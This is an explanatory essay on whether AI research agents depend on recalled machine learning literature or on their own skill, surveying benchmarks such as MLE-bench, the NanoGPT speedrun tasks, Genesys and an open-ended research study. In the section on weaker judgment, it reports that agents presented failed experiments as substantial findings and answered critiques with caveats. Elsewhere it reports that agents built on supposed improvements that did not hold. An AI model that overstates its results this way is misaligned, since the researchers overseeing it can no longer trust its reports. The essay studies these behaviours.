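A more recent cutoff would allow larger models and a more relevant test. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, built mostly for finance research. An experimenter could take a model with a cutoff at the end of 2016, before the transformer appeared, and ask it to improve on the LSTM, which the transformer later replaced. Its training data would include the earlier machine learning literature, so the test would measure whether it could find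 the field's next step rather than rebuild the field. But the largest of these models has only 4 billion weights and would probably struggle to run the experiments.

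## Whether today's AI research agents rely on recall

Every AI system that does machine learning work today has presumably trained on the field's papers and code, so the evidence on how much it relies on them is indirect. Researchers can check whether an agent (a language model that runs commands and edits files on its own) has copied a published answer, or give it more or fewer documents to work from. But they can't remove what it learned about machine learning in training, so none of these results shows what an agent could do without that knowledge.

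### Checks for memorized answers

Many tests of machine learning engineering reuse old competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. Winners often explain their methods afterward, so a model may have read the solution before it attempts the problem. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in *MLE-bench*. They gave agents 24 hours for each of 75 competitions and awarded a medal when the result would have earned one on the human leaderboard. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, won medals in 16.9 percent of competitions.

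In one check, the researchers measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition. They averaged the probabilities it assigned to the tokens of the competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which winners typically write. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they saw in training. If GPT-4o had relied on the winners' advice, it should have performed better in the competitions its base model was more familiar with, but the researchers found no correlation between familiarity and performance.

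Chan and colleagues also rewrote all 75 descriptions to hide their origin, removing each competition's name and every reference to Kaggle. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5 percent of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4 percent with the disguised ones. Plagiarism software found no sign that the medal-winning programs had copied popular public solutions.

These checks test for memory of particular solutions, but a model also learns more general knowledge from the literature. Suppose the task in a competition is to write a program that finds tumors in scans. This is still an image problem when the competition's name is removed, so a model that has read which networks work well on images has the same advantage with or without the name. That knowledge would also help about equally in familiar and unfamiliar competitions. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that reused strategies are hard to detect,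 and they do not guarantee that their results will hold for later models.

Some later checks also look for copied answers. In *MLE-STAR* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared an agent's final programs with 25 popular Kaggle discussions and judged all the programs sufficiently different. Other researchers choose problems whose solutions can't be in the training data. *TML-Bench* (2026) uses only competitions that began after the tested models' knowledge cutoffs, with internet access turned off, and *CoMind* (2025) tested its agent in eight competitions that were still running. An agent can't have memorized solutions to such problems, but it may still recall methods, since a technique from 2015 might solve a competition from late 2025. *AgentGA* (2026) states that scores on public Kaggle problems depend on the public knowledge the model already has.

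*ReplicationBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce results from astrophysics papers, also checked how well models could do from memory alone by not letting them run code. They guessed the right answer less than 9 percent of the time.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, made a similar comparison on MLE-bench. In one condition, a model had to write a complete program from a description of the problem and the data, and saw only the error message if the program crashed. In the other, it could explore the data, run code and debug for up to six hours. Letting the model work this way made a bigger difference than anything else they tested, including elaborate search strategies and teams of agents. With 24 hours per competition, an agent using the open model GLM 5.2 won medals in 55.7 percent of attempts on a subset of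 14 competitions.

An agent that only reproduced remembered solutions would have gained much less from running code. But a half-remembered method also needs testing and debugging, so the gain doesn't show that the agents worked everything out for themselves.

Recall has caused more visible trouble in ordinary software engineering. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified over concerns that models had seen the problems, and Anthropic excludes problems that show signs of memorization from its main scores. For its own benchmark, *SWE Atlas* compared the lines that models added with those in the reference solution, dividing the number of lines found in both by the number found in either. Correct solutions by Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.51, which the researchers consider too low for word-for-word memorization. At that score, however, two solutions of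 equal length share about two thirds of their lines. Some of that overlap is unavoidable, because there may be only one sensible way to fix a small bug.

### Reproducing known improvements

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun offers a more direct test of what agents do with published ideas. Entrants race to train a language model with 124 million weights to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, they cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three. Each record comes with its code and a summary of what changed.

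Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of these records into tasks. The agent gets the code for the previous record and tries to match the next one. Its score is the share of the human improvement that it recovers:

share recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − new record)

If the old record is 10 minutes, the new one is 8 and the agent gets to 9.5, it has recovered 25 percent.

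Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20 percent on average, even though some of the solutions may have been in the models' training data. The researchers then gave the agents an outline of the new code (pseudocode), a written description, a short paper-style summary, or all three. The table shows the results for one of the five search methods tested.

| Model | Pseudocode | Description | Short paper | All three |
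|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 43% | 17% | 25% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% | 7% | 20% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 16% | 16% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18% | 14% | 19% | 20% |

Missing ideas were evidently not these agents' only limitation. In the experiment on forgotten algorithms, a description of every step restored most of the models' success, but here even the best agent recovered less than half of the improvement when given all three hints. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and wrote faulty code. When o3-mini had to build on its own earlier solutions instead of the human records, it recovered about 60 percent of the first improvement, 20 percent of the second and none of the third.

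One record depended on FlexAttention, a programming tool released in August 2024, possibly after the training data for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 ended. When Zhao and colleagues added a blog post about the tool, with examples, to the prompt, the share recovered fell from 10 to 6 percent for o3-mini and from 9 to 7 percent for DeepSeek-R1. If this were typical, pasting a paper into the prompt would be a poor substitute for training on it, and withholding papers from training would limit more than what a model can recall.

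That result may not be typical, because the test covered one tool and two models that are now old. *D2K-Bench* (2026) asked newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, to write GPU kernels for 26 tasks with and without an expert's design. Across all the models, the designs increased the share of kernels that were both correct and fast. Current models therefore still benefit from expert knowledge in the prompt, despite everything in their training data.

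There appear to be no published scores for 2026 models on the 2025 benchmark, but several teams have run agents on versions of the contest itself. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents tried to reduce the number of training steps by changing the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights) and a few related settings. Two agents made about 10,000 runs in total, and one of them, using Claude Opus 4.7, reached 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

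The agents had help from human entries. In *the era of (auto) research*, a talk about the project, Bakouch (2026) said that the team restarted the agents with recent human records after the agents lost the lead. In posts collected by the website Trendshift, critics on X also complained that the agents had read other entrants' proposed code online. These complaints are weak evidence, but if they are right, the result shows little about what the agents could have found alone.

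Prime Intellect later ran 18 models on the optimizer task. Claude Fable 5 cut the step count from 3,290 to 2,726, closing 81.7 percent of the gap to a human record of 2,600. It had closed about 41 percent after a day and reached its best result after 8.7 days. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6 percent of the gap and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 35.9 percent. According to Plushcap's summary of the results, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the leading models generally found known optimizer techniques rather than fundamentally new methods.

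This is the best sign here that strong agents draw on the literature. An agent that remembers fifty published optimizer tricks can spend its time testing them, which is much easier than inventing them. But an agent could also have found some of them by experiment, and the final code would look the same.

Other agents have contributed less. Intology's *NanoGPT-Bench* reports that coding agents recovered only 9.3 percent of human progress. They spent most of their computing time adjusting settings. Some reasoned about changes to the algorithm but tended not to implement them. *Aster* (2026) lists three AI contributions to the main speedrun record, which made training 0.9, 1.3 and 1.6 percent faster. Aster made the largest, using kernels that loaded data more efficiently and avoided repeating calculations. Many of these gains took careful engineering but no new idea about how models learn.

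### A research system with and without its library

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) comes closest to measuring what the literature adds. Its system, Genesys, designs new language model architectures. Genesys starts from five human designs, including the transformer, and can search a library of 297 papers on the subject, many with code, as well as other papers online.

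In Genesys, one agent picks an earlier design, looks up relevant work and proposes a change. Another reviews the proposal and sends it back if it is weak or too similar to earlier ones. Once a proposal passes, other agents write the code piece by piece, with automatic checks at each step. The system then trains a small model with the new design, tests it on standard benchmarks, and uses the score to decide which designs to develop further.

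The researchers ran the system with different parts removed. The table shows how much average benchmark performance improved over 300 designs and how often designs produced errors during testing.

| Version | Improvement | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.10% | 8.61% |
| No literature | 3.37% | 7.67% |
| No experimental results | 2.20% | 27.31% |
| Only the five starting designs to build on | 0.01% | 21.09% |

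Without the literature, the system kept more than four fifths of its improvement and made slightly fewer errors. Losing its experimental results reduced its improvement by more than twice as much as losing the literature did. Its progress was less steady without the literature, though with so few runs some of the difference could be due to chance.

The experiment removed only the agents' access to papers while they worked. The language models behind them had presumably read many of the same papers in training, and the five starting designs also came from the literature. Looking up a paper adds little if the model already knows what it contains, so the 0.73-point loss is probably a lower bound on what the literature contributes. The result still suggests that once a model has been trained on a field's papers, results from its own experiments help it more than access to those papers.

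At 350 million weights, Genesys matched human designs but did not substantially outperform them. Its best discovered design averaged 61.81 percent on nine benchmarks, against 61.78 percent for an ordinary transformer.

### Strong engineering and weaker judgment

The largest measured gains are in engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview made a small model's training code run about 52 times as fast in April 2026, up from about three times for Claude Opus 4 a year earlier. Mythos 5 has since scored higher on the same task. The figures are Anthropic's own, and it warns that they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. As with the later scores, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from remembered techniques.

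Anthropic also describes a more open-ended AI safety task, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized production models.

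Independent researchers have found that agents get much weaker results when they have no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, a GPU budget and web access. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a top conference. The answers were unpublished, so the agents could not remember them or look them up.

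The agents did all of the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken GPU environments and produced complete papers. Humans helped only with matters such as a bug in the agent software, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. But the authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents went wrong after choosing their first hypotheses, which the researchers thought were similar to their own initial approaches. The agents rejected these hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both spent less than half of their model budget. When experiments failed, the agents presented the failures as substantial findings, though a few weak tests can't show that no approach would work.

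Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. However, the researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and nearly all the failures recurred. Results on better-defined research problems are more mixed. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent using GPT-5 sometimes matched or beat the best human result, but its scores varied greatly between attempts.

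Agents also misread their own results. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined 310 experiments from eight NanoGPT speedrun attempts. Only 16 percent of the results that agents took to be improvements beat the best result so far in that attempt, yet agents built on 91 percent of these supposed improvements. Some of the other 84 percent may have improved on a weaker starting point, so the true error rate could be lower. An agent that builds on false gains can waste days of careful engineering.

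Anthropic has tried to measure judgment by asking Claude to choose the next step in real research sessions. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and showed Claude only the work up to that point. A separate Claude model, acting as judge, could see how the session ended and preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Claude may be useful for catching some mistakes, but researchers at their best still choose better. Anthropic says large gaps remain in choosing goals.

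OpenAI's figures fit the same pattern. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Even among successful tasks of four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, but this partly reflects what researchers choose to delegate, so it doesn't measure how well agents would plan.

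### What the reading contributes

These agents have read the literature and still show poor judgment, so reading the field isn't enough to make a good researcher. The literature may still matter, because the agents might have even worse judgment without it. The results don't measure how much of their judgment came from reading.

A computer can score most of the stronger abilities, so models can learn them from practice and ordinary code as well as from papers. A model trained without the papers might therefore keep most of its engineering ability, though it would take longer to find standard tricks.

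Judgment is harder to replace, because it depends heavily on experience of the field and few scored tasks teach it. Published papers report few failures, which could explain why agents that have read thousands of them still abandon good ideas too early. If so, the agents may need practice at running whole projects, including ones that fail.

Kirgis and colleagues found that when the agents had other AI systems review their drafts during the projects, the reviews raised many of the faults that the human authors later identified. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than changing the research. The models could apparently describe good research much better than they could do it, and they may plausibly have learned to describe it from reading papers and reviews. But both of the agents' papers deserved rejection, so the AI reviewers might have criticized any paper they were given.

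The agents' hypotheses may depend more on reading. They were close to the human authors' first ideas, and the most likely reason is that both had read the same literature. Without it, an agent might start from worse ideas and test them just as badly. Or it might reach similar hypotheses from statistics and general reasoning.

Success on a new problem wouldn't settle this either. An agent that designs an optimizer better than every published one can't have remembered the answer, but it may have learned from papers what an optimizer does, which designs have already failed, how to tune the comparison fairly and what a healthy loss curve looks like. Its success would be good evidence of research skill, but wouldn't show where that skill came from.

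The speedrun records could help to separate recall from skill, because each has a date. A researcher could test similar models whose training data end before and after a record's publication, first without hints and then with the explanation in the prompt. The later model's advantage would point to recall if it disappeared once both had the explanation, and to skill if it remained. This would measure the effect of training on text about one improvement, and both models would still have been trained on most of the field's literature.
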